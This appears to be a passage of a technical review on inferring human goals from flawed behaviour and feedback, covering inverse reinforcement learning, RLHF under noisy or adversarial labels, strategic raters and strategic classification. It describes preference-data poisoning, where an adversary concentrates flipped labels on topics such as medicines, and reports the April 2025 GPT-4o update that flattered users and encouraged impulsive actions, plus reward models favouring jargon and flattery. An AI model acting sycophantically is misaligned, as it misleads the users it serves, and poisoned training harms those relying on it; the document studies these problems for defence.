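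These results do not distinguish trivial mistakes from disastrous ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. The paper proves that under the Boltzmann model, and any other in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1.

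In the park example, a courier with β = 1 takes the path 50.1% of the time if w is 3.004 and 49.9% of the time if w is 2.996. The behaviour is nearly identical, but the preferred route is different. Choosing the wrong route here loses only 0.004 points, so the distance overstates the mistake. But a courier with β = 0.001 would also take the path 50.1% of the time if it were better by 4 points, and the same mistake would then lose 4 points.

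Errors in the discount rate can be just as harmful. Suppose a candidate reward gives 9,900 points for entering a café and takes away 10,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.99, the penalty counts as 9,900, so the two cancel out and do not affect behaviour. A learner that assumes this rate therefore cannot determine whether the reward and penalty are part of the person's goal. If the true rate is 0.98, the penalty counts as only 9,800 and each visit earns 100 points, enough to outweigh everything else in the park. With larger numbers, the same thing happens however close the two rates are. In general, no learner that discounts in this way can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if its rate is even slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

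This does not contradict Hong and colleagues' bound, because they assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the café example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real tasks. They also point out that two tiny rewards can have almost the same parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Both objections are sound, but guarantees are still possible over a restricted set of rewards, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. For example, if no single reward or penalty may exceed 10 points, the café can distort the value of a visit by at most 0.1. However, the restricted set must include the true goal.

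Villin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards are restricted, a robot that learns from a slightly mistaken person performs about as well in new environments as that person would, apart from an error that shrinks with more data.

### Biases that reveal more than rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people with known goals to test how larger errors affect goal inference. They altered one part at a time of the standard calculation of an action's value. Some of the simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, some believed they could control random events, and others looked only a few steps ahead. The robot then inferred each person's goal using either the correct model of the bias or the Boltzmann model.

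With the correct model, many biased people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational ones did. In small random environments, every type of bias except a version of loss aversion was more informative than rationality at some strength. A simulated driving task shows why bias can help. Drivers had to merge into traffic, and each had one of four goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their goal, while those who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The robot typically gave the true goal a probability of 50% after watching the short-sighted drivers, compared with 25%, the same as guessing, after watching the far-sighted ones.

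The advantage disappeared when the robot had the wrong model. The damage from treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational was much larger than the differences between biases, and sometimes the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs, as in the locker example. But an approximate model was often enough. A robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So did a robot that modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person had a fixed planning horizon. However, Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person only one bias, and real people have several at once.

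### Options the person never considered

A model can correctly describe how people choose between options but be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

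Suppose the flashy bag is 2 points better if the shopper cares about packaging and 2 points worse if they care about value. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes β = 1 assigns an 88% probability to the shopper caring about packaging after they buy the flashy bag once, and 99.8% after they buy it three times. But if the shopper only noticed the flashy bag each time, the purchases are no evidence of which they care about.

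Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids where a robot had to cross or avoid lava. They measured regret against a robot that knew which routes the person had considered. In most cases the error changed nothing, and the median regret was zero. The average depended on how the robot's list of routes differed from the person's:

| The robot's list | Did the person consider the best route? | Average regret |
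|---|---|---|
| Contains all of the person's routes and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Overlaps with the person's routes | Yes | −0.001 |
| Contains all of the person's routes and more | No | 0.23 |
| Overlaps with the person's routes | No | 2.06 |

The worst single case had a regret of 24.7. Inference fails this badly when the person's choice is the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, the person knew only two long routes through lava and chose the slightly better one. The robot's list left out the other bad route but included shorter routes with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long journey through as much lava as possible.

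Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst one on it. That would have helped in the lava example but not in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. Their simulated people always chose the best route they had considered, so these results don't cover ordinary mistakes in choosing.

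### Acting on a goal that remains uncertain

In the more recent *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the action that minimizes the largest possible loss over the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the data. Most existing methods instead pick one reward from this set and act as if it were true.

Suppose the couriers' demonstrations leave w anywhere between 2 and 5. A robot that picks w = 2 crosses the lawn and loses 2 points per trip if w is really 5. A robot that always takes the path loses at most 1 point per trip, and one that takes the path with probability 2/3 loses at most 0.67 on average. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task, and it depends on what the task is. If the robot instead had to estimate how many points better the path is than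 the lawn, the true value could be anywhere from −1 to 2, so even the best estimate, 0.5, could be off by 1.5.

Their approach deals with ambiguity but not with a wrong human model. If w is really 1, because a demonstrator made larger errors than the model allowed, the robot loses 1.33 points on average, twice the supposed maximum. Dropping the human model would avoid this, but then every goal would fit the demonstrations. Applying a result by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that every policy would then risk at least half of the largest possible regret. For instance, if w could be anything from 0 to 6, either route could lose 3 points, and the robot could do no better than toss a coin and lose up to 1.5 points on average.

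Other researchers model specific causes of error instead of using a generic noise model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from a person who is still learning the task, whereas earlier methods generally assumed that a person's behavior stays fixed. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on what they remember, but whose memories fade or change. For example, someone who searches several odd places for a phone may just have forgotten where they last used it.

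One program keeps a set of guesses about how quickly the user forgets and, for each guess, a set of possibilities for what the user remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. In a simulated maze, where the user had to see an object, remember it and then turn towards the matching exit, the program recovered the user's memory limit in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use that estimate to decide whether the user needs a small reminder or direct instructions. But the program was given the maze and the general form of forgetting in advance, and the simulated users followed that form exactly. The experiment shows that the program can measure a known kind of forgetting, but not that real people forget in that way.

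## Learning from comparisons when some answers are false

Someone who can't write a good summary can often tell which of two summaries is better. Preference training uses such judgements instead of demonstrations. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score answers. Further training makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

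### From picks to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects picks with scores. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has the score r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1, which T-REX also uses for ranked demonstrations. It can be inverted to calculate the gap between two answers' scores from raters' choices. The gap is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share who pick A divided by the share who pick B. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Raters don't have to compare every pair, because the gaps add up. If 75% also prefer B to a third answer, C, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C.

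### What 10% of false answers can do

Suppose that each pick has a 10% chance of flipping, for instance because raters sometimes click the wrong button. Of every 100 picks, 75 should favour A. On average 7.5 of those flip to B and 2.5 of the other 25 flip to A, so the learner sees 70% for A. If it knows the flip rate, it can undo the damage exactly:

(0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.75.

A learner that ignores the flips still ranks A above B, but it estimates the gap at 0.85 instead of 1.10. Larger gaps shrink more. For example, the flips turn a 99% preference into 89%, which cuts the estimated gap from 4.60 to 2.11. The estimated gaps are also no longer additive. The observed preferences would be 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 82% for A over C, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts 84% for A over C from the first two.

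Now suppose that an adversary may flip any 10% of the labels. Flipping only picks for A lowers the observed share to 65%. The observed share would also be 65% if the true share were 55% and the adversary had flipped 10% of the labels towards A. A learner given the limit but not the direction of the flips can therefore only place the true share between 55% and 75%, and the gap between 0.20 and 1.10. Collecting more labels doesn't narrow these ranges. If the observed share is between 40% and 60%, the labels don't even establish which answer people prefer.

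Diochnos distinguishes such poisoning, where the adversary has a budget and chooses which examples to corrupt, from noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary can corrupt. The adversary in Sloan's result falls in between, because it can change a label only if a coin toss allows it. If chance selects 10% of the labels, about three quarters of those were picks for A, and the adversary changes them to B.

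| Source of false answers | Observed share for A when the truth is 75% | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Each label flips with 10% probability | 70% | 75% |
| Chance selects 10% of labels and an adversary sets them | 67.5% | 64% to 75% |
| An adversary flips any 10% of labels | 65% | 55% to 75% |

These figures assume a single pair of answers. Over a whole dataset, an adversary can concentrate its false labels on certain comparisons, as in Diochnos's example. If a fifth of the comparisons concern medicines, flipping 10% of all labels is enough to turn a 75% preference for the better answer into a 75% preference for the worse one on every question about medicines.

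### The limit for malicious examples

An adversary who submits comparisons, instead of only relabelling them, also chooses which items to compare. Kearns and Li showed that, against this stronger adversary, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the malicious share of the examples reaches ε/(1 + ε), because the adversary can then show a rare case equally often with each label. For example, no learner can guarantee an error below 10% when 9.1% of the examples are malicious, or below 1% when just under 1% are.

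Kearns and Li also show that the limit is roughly right. For a finite list of candidate rules, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples achieves a target error of ε as long as the malicious share of examples stays below ε/4. For a 10% error, that share is 2.5%. Finding that rule may take impractically long, however.

A system that learns only from approved examples, such as answers with a thumbs-up, can be far more fragile. Suppose one of 21 rare types of answer is unacceptable, and the other 20 each make up 0.5% of honest approvals, or 10% in total. If false approvals make the unacceptable type equally common, the learner cannot tell which type it is. The learner can reject all 21 types and lose 10% of the acceptable answers, or it can guess. When the rule is a checklist of conditions on n yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li prove that the tolerable share of false approvals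 is below ε/(n − 1). This limit holds even if the false approvals are innocent mistakes. Rejected examples would solve the problem for random mistakes, because the unacceptable type would appear among them much more often than the others.

### When most of the data are false

In the example of the eleven advisers, a hostile majority left the homeowner with no better than even odds. A learner facing such a majority can still offer a weaker guarantee through list-decodable learning, which Balcan and others introduced in 2008. The learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate.

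Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, developed this idea for datasets in which only a share α of the points is genuine and the rest can be anything. Suppose a hotel has 1,000 ratings on a 100-point scale. Three hundred honest guests gave scores around 70, 300 fake accounts gave scores around 20, and another 300 fake accounts gave scores around 95. The other 100 ratings are scattered. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which cluster is honest, but a list of 20, 70 and 95 includes a good estimate of the honest guests' average. False ratings close to 70 would hardly change that estimate, and false ratings far from 70 can form separate clusters. Only about 1/α clusters can be as large as the honest one, so the list stays short.

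The accuracy depends on the genuine share α and the spread σ of the genuine data. If more than half of the data are genuine, Charikar and colleagues' method returns a single average with an error proportional to σ. At or below one half, it returns a list whose best entry has an error of about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing the genuine share from 25% to 4% therefore makes the bound 2.5 times as large. The method applies to many tasks that minimize an average of convex losses, including fitting Bradley–Terry scores when each score is a weighted sum of known features.

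A learner can then use a few trusted examples to pick the right entry from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the length doubles the number of points. Conversely, if three verified points would be enough to solve a problem, a learner without any can draw random triples from the untrusted data and solve the problem once for each triple. When a quarter of the data are genuine, one triple in 64 is entirely genuine, so 200 triples have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

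Verified data can't fix a list whose best entry is poor. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses this weakness, which it attributes to the low accuracy of earlier algorithms' lists. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner can get a PAC guarantee for threshold rules even when most crowd workers are adversarial, provided the rest are right more often than wrong on every case.

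### Preference learning under a corruption budget

Researchers have shown that ordinary users can insert false content into a model through their ratings. A developer who trains on such ratings therefore needs bounds that allow for some hostile answers and for raters who misreport out of self-interest.

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that shows a user two items in every round and learns only which one the user picks. The user misjudges the difference in value between the items, but less so with practice. In round t, the error is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. An adversary who knows the user's true tastes, the history and both items chooses the error within this limit. If the constant is 1 and ρ is 0.75, the adversary can lower the probability that the user picks the better item from 75% to 52% in the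 first round, but only to 73% in round 10,000.

Regret here measures how far the user's probability of picking the best item over each item shown exceeds one half, added up over all rounds. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every learner's regret over T rounds is at least of the order

d × max(√T, T^ρ),

where d is the number of features that describe an item. When ρ is at most 0.5, the misjudgements don't change the order of this bound. When ρ is 0.75, the second term is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for the first. The bound holds even if the learner knows ρ, and Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, which does know it, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs no earlier data because it chooses the comparisons itself, but the user's tastes must have a single peak, with value falling ever more steeply away from it.

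Earlier lower bounds for adversaries whose errors need not shrink have the same form. People who improve with practice may therefore be no easier to learn from than an adversary with the same total budget. Cheng and colleagues say the similarity suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the earlier bounds assume different kinds of items and tastes.

Regret can stay moderate with no limit on the adversary if the adversary can change only the preferences. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) shows that the best achievable regret grows as T^(2/3) when an oblivious adversary fixes an arbitrary sequence of preferences in advance. This is possible because each answer, though noisy, reflects the preferences used to score the learner in that round. If the answers were lies about fixed preferences, an unlimited adversary could make opposite preferences look identical.

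Some developers care most about rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by its average result over the worst share α of its runs. After each run, a rater compares it with a fixed reference run. The adversary sees the rater's true answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C answers in K runs. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the algorithm's regret is at most of the order

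(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

The damage from false answers is thus proportional to C. If only the worst fifth of runs counts, this second term is five times as large as for an ordinary average, because the errors may all affect those runs. The constant κ is the smallest rate at which the probability of a pick changes with value. It is 0.19 if no run beats or loses to the reference more than 75% of the time, but 0.01 if some do so 99% of the time, which makes the bound about 19 times larger.

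The algorithm needs a valid upper limit on C, the number of false answers, and known features that determine the reward. It doesn't need stored data that cover good policies, because it explores for itself. Before it receives a rater's answer, it reduces the weight of the comparison if it has little data on runs of that kind, since a false answer would otherwise have the most influence there. This limits the influence of each comparison, and therefore the total influence of C false answers.

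In simulations with 6,000 runs, 20 flips and α = 0.2, Ni and Lai's algorithm ended with an average regret of 2,603 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack. A version that allowed for flips but weighted all comparisons equally ended with 5,367 to 5,505. A version that ignored flips sometimes had lower regret than the robust versions, so the caution that makes the guarantee valid can worsen performance in a particular case. But with 80 flips, the range that the non-robust version gave for the reward excluded the true reward at some point in each of the ten trials.

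A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect comparisons that the dataset lacks. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for several agents, such as two delivery robots that meet at a narrow gate. Each comparison records which of two runs is better for each robot. The attacker sees the whole dataset and can change a fraction ε of it, including the runs themselves. Nika and colleagues measure the result by the Nash gap, the sum of what each robot could gain by changing its policy while the other's stayed fixed.

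How the gap grows with ε depends on what the clean data cover. With uniform coverage, the runs vary in every direction that could matter to the reward, and the bound on the gap is almost proportional to ε. Unilateral coverage requires only that the data represent one equilibrium, where neither robot gains by changing its strategy alone, and what happens when one robot departs from it. The bound then grows with √ε. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% cuts the corruption term to about a quarter under uniform coverage, but only to half under unilateral coverage. It is an open question whether any method can do better than √ε under unilateral coverage.

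The bound for uniform coverage is less useful for long tasks than its dependence on ε suggests, because one factor in the full theorem grows exponentially with the number of steps. At ten steps, this factor multiplies one term of the bound by about 22,000. Both algorithms must also search every combination of the agents' policies, which is infeasible for most problems. A third algorithm keeps the √ε rate and runs much faster, but it finds only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices.

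Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes that answer than the original model did. Training adjusts these probabilities until the Bradley–Terry formula fits the picks. A noise-robust version assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate η and replaces the usual loss for each comparison with

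[(1 − η) × loss for the recorded pick − η × loss for the opposite pick] / (1 − 2η).

If the flip rate η is 10%, the recorded pick gets a weight of 1.125 and the opposite pick a weight of −0.125. When 70% of the recorded picks are for A, the total weight on A is 1.125 × 0.70 − 0.125 × 0.30 = 0.75, the same as it would be without flips. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that with n comparisons and d parameters, the trained policy's shortfall is at most of the order √(d/n)/(1 − 2η). The bound is therefore 1.25 times as large with 10% flips as with none, and five times as large with 40%. It also requires the original model's answers to vary enough in every feature that the policy uses.

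This guarantee doesn't cover adversaries, because it assumes that answers are flipped at random, regardless of their content. If an adversary has lowered the share from 75% to 65%, correcting for 10% random flips raises it only to 69%. The correction also depends on the assumed flip rate. A developer who assumes 20% when the true rate is 10% would correct the observed 70% to 83% instead of 75%.

### Errors that many raters share

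None of these corrections removes a bias that honest raters share. If most raters like confident answers whether or not they are correct, the Bradley–Terry model treats confidence as part of what people want. Asking more raters doesn't help if they have the same bias.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such patterns in 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. Raters chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other wasn't, and the answer containing jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score differences of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon. These figures alone don't prove bias, because the answers with lists may also have been better in other ways.

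The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on the dataset disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a clear positive one with a reward model's (0.36).

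A slight tendency in the data can have a large effect on a trained model. If jargon is worth 0.18 points, a rater comparing two otherwise equal answers picks the one with jargon 54% of the time. A reward model with the same gap scores the answer with jargon higher every time, so a language model trained to maximize that score can raise it by using jargon in every answer.

Comparing reward models with the human majority can miss biases that people share. The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but they disagreed with people less about lists than about any other feature, because people also liked lists. The test can't determine whether the lists made those answers more useful. People chose the flattering answer in about half of cases, while three leading chatbots of the time, used as judges, chose it in roughly 75% to 85%.

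Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra comparisons in which a good answer beat an exaggerated version of a worse one. The average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected. Like the correction for random flips, this one works only if the developer knows how large the error is.

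### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see there was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

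OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

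The explanation doesn't require any user to have lied, since someone can honestly give a thumbs-up to an answer they liked even if it was bad for them. There may have been no false labels to count against a corruption budget, only a mismatch between what the ratings measured and what OpenAI wanted to know.

The same mismatch affected the checks before release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. If these users shared a bias with the people whose ratings had trained the model, that bias would have raised the scores in both training and the trial, and a larger trial would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

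Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive results from users, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

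## People who answer or act strategically

A chatbot developer asks five raters how long the chatbot's answers should be. Their true ideals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 pages, and each rater wants the final length to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If the developer uses the mean of the raters' answers and everyone is honest, the length will be 0.52 pages. If the last rater reports 5.0 instead of 0.9, it will be 1.34 pages.

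A hostile rater might report 5.0, or 500, just to spoil the result. A strategic rater wouldn't, because 1.34 is even further from 0.9 than 0.52 is. Their best lie is 2.8, which moves the mean to exactly 0.9. If the developer uses the median instead, no lie helps:

| Last rater's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 2.8 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 5.0 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.4 |

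Any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.5 moves it further from 0.9. The other four raters can't gain by lying either. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can improve their own outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report.

With the median, the developer gets five honest answers even if all five raters are strategic, because honesty is each rater's best strategy. Methods that tolerate arbitrary false labels, by contrast, fail or return only a list of candidates once most of the labels may be false. The median's guarantee does not extend to hostile raters, since three of them could put the median anywhere.

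The guarantee needs an assumption about what the raters want. For example, a rater whose ideal is 0.9 pages but who prefers 0.4 to 0.5 can gain by reporting 0.

### Raters who exaggerate

Raters who compare pairs of answers don't give scores, but they can still exaggerate their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who values a rhyming answer one point more than a similar plain one picks it 73% of the time. If that rater picks it every time, they appear to care far more about rhyme than they do.

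*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters with different tastes. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and a strategic rater answers as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward under the raters' true weights.

Suppose one rater cares only about clarity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like clarity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises the first rater's actual reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the second's from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater.

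A rater who lies can cause harm far greater than their own gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can push total welfare close to zero under a method that maximizes the average. In a version of their example with eleven raters, ten value only helpfulness and the eleventh values only humour, all at 1 point per unit. Answer A has 0.99 units of helpfulness. Answer B has 0.01 units of humour and one unit of rhyme, which nobody values. The eleventh rater claims to value rhyme at 10 points, the most that the method accepts. B then scores 10 and A scores 9.9, so the method chooses B. The true total drops from 9.9 to 0.01, and the eleventh rater gains only 0.01.

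This is a worst case, because the honest raters use only a tenth of the permitted strength. It also requires that raters can fake how strongly they prefer an answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters can misreport only which answer they prefer, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides issue by issue.

### What strategyproofness costs

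The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies when voters may have any preferences and three or more options can win. It shows that the only strategyproof rule without randomness is dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite. Strategyproof rules that use randomness can do little more than pick the dictator at random.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that, with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. Suppose each of ten raters has a favorite answer that is worth 1 point to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a shared second choice at 0.99. If a randomly chosen dictator picks the answer, the total is 1 point, while the shared choice would have given 9.9, and more data can't close this gap.

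Their remedy, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids the theorem by restricting the problem to cases where the system can set the average level of each feature independently. The clarity and warmth example is not such a case, because more clarity meant less warmth.

The method first estimates each rater's weights from their picks, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within those margins. With exact estimates, it would set each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. For an odd number of raters, this is a majority vote on each feature. A rater who is outvoted can't change the result by exaggerating, and the others already have the result they want.

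Real estimates contain errors, which can flip the sign of a weight close to zero, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With n comparisons per rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is of the order

κ√(d/n).

Here κ is small if the rater's comparisons cover every policy the system might choose. Covering only the best policy isn't enough, because a lie could steer the system towards any of the others. With the same coverage, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain.

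If the raters are honest, or follow whichever strategy is best for them regardless of the others, the shortfall in average welfare is at most of the order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater makes 16 times as many comparisons. The factor k remains even when all the raters want the same thing and have no reason to lie.

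The first term is also too optimistic when preferences are lopsided. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the mean as raters are added, which is true only if preferences are roughly symmetric. If 60% of raters mildly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 but the median is −0.1. The median ignores how strongly the 40% like jokes, even if they are sincere, so the method removes the jokes however many raters the developer asks.

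Other methods tolerate some lying or use payments to discourage it. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, though it is not strictly strategyproof. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that use payments. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, each participant pays for the loss that their report causes the others. The eleventh rater would owe the equivalent of 9.9 points for a gain of 0.01. Peer-prediction schemes pay raters based on how their answers compare with one another, which can reward honesty even when nobody can check the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

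### Applicants who change their features

People can also influence a system by changing what it observes about them. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to select pupils. But once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody will read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a two-step game. The decision-maker publishes a classifier, and each applicant then decides whether to change their features, at a cost that both sides know. The decision-maker wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

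The game assumes applicants give a best response, meaning they know the rule and choose whatever leaves them best off. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so an applicant will change their features if doing so gets them accepted and costs less than 2.

Suppose a bank's applicants repay their loans if their credit score is above 60 out of 100 and default otherwise. They can raise their score without becoming more reliable, for instance by opening extra accounts. Each point costs them 0.2 and a loan is worth 2 to them, so they will add up to 10 points to get one. If the bank sets its threshold at 60, everyone who started above 50 gets a loan, including some who will default. If it sets the threshold at 70, only those who started above 60 get a loan, so every decision is correct. However, reliable applicants who started between 60 and 70 now have to pay to raise their scores.

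Hardt and colleagues extend this idea to many features when costs are separable. In the simplest case, each set of feature values has a score, and moving to a set with a higher score costs the difference. Moving between sets with the same score costs nothing, so the decision-maker can use a single threshold on the score without losing accuracy. The algorithm tries the possible thresholds on a sample, counts the errors that would remain after gaming, and keeps the threshold with the fewest.

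With high probability, the learned classifier's accuracy is within ε of the best any classifier could achieve against gaming, which may be well below 100%. The proof is also conservative, and requires about 400,000 examples to guarantee accuracy within 10 percentage points of that best with 95% confidence.

For general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a classifier that no small change would improve is intractable under a similar assumption.

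### When people respond imperfectly

If everyone gave a best response, the bank would see many applicants at exactly 70 and none just below. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real data rarely look like this. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for good loan rates. The distribution of scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks while teachers could adjust the scores, but not after grading reforms in 2012.

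They also cite a field experiment in Kenya, in which an app rewarded people if it predicted that they had a high income. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction.

A threshold designed for perfect responses can do worse than one that ignores gaming. Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and 60% of applicants never game. If the bank sets the threshold at 70, it rejects the reliable non-gamers between 60 and 70, who are 6% of all applicants, whereas a threshold of 60 wrongly accepts the gamers between 50 and 60, who are only 4%.

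Retraining doesn't solve the problem. When the threshold is 70, all the gamers between 60 and 70 have moved up to it. The only people left in that range are reliable non-gamers, so the bank can reduce its errors on the new data by lowering the threshold to 60. Unreliable gamers then gather at 60, which gives the bank a reason to raise the threshold again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with a single score, no threshold is stable if some fraction of people, however small and chosen at random, never game. A stable threshold does exist if everyone games perfectly or nobody games.

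They also prove that assuming perfect responses leads to the highest optimal threshold within a broad class of models. In these models, people never spend more on gaming than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the threshold falls. This assumption therefore also puts the greatest burden on qualified people.

In the noisy-response model, each person misperceives the rule by a random amount and responds optimally to what they perceive. Suppose a bank's threshold is 70. An applicant with a score of 66 who thinks the threshold is 68 moves to 68 and is rejected. An applicant with a score of 62 who thinks it is 74 doesn't try, because moving 12 points would cost too much. These errors spread people out, whereas exact responses would leave a crowd at the threshold and a gap just below it. Small changes in the threshold then have small effects, and a locally stable rule exists even if some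 people never game the rule. With a single score and a cost proportional to the distance moved, the optimal threshold also burdens qualified people strictly less than it would if everyone responded exactly.

The bank could estimate σ, the typical size of the misperception, by surveying people before it uses any classifier. If its estimate is s and there are m features, the extra error from using s is at most

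√(m × |σ² − s²| / min(σ², s²)).

This bound shows that the extra error disappears as the estimate of σ improves, but it is too weak to reassure most banks. With one feature, overestimating σ by 1% allows up to 14 percentage points of extra error, and overestimating it by 10% allows up to 46.

### Random rules and secret rules

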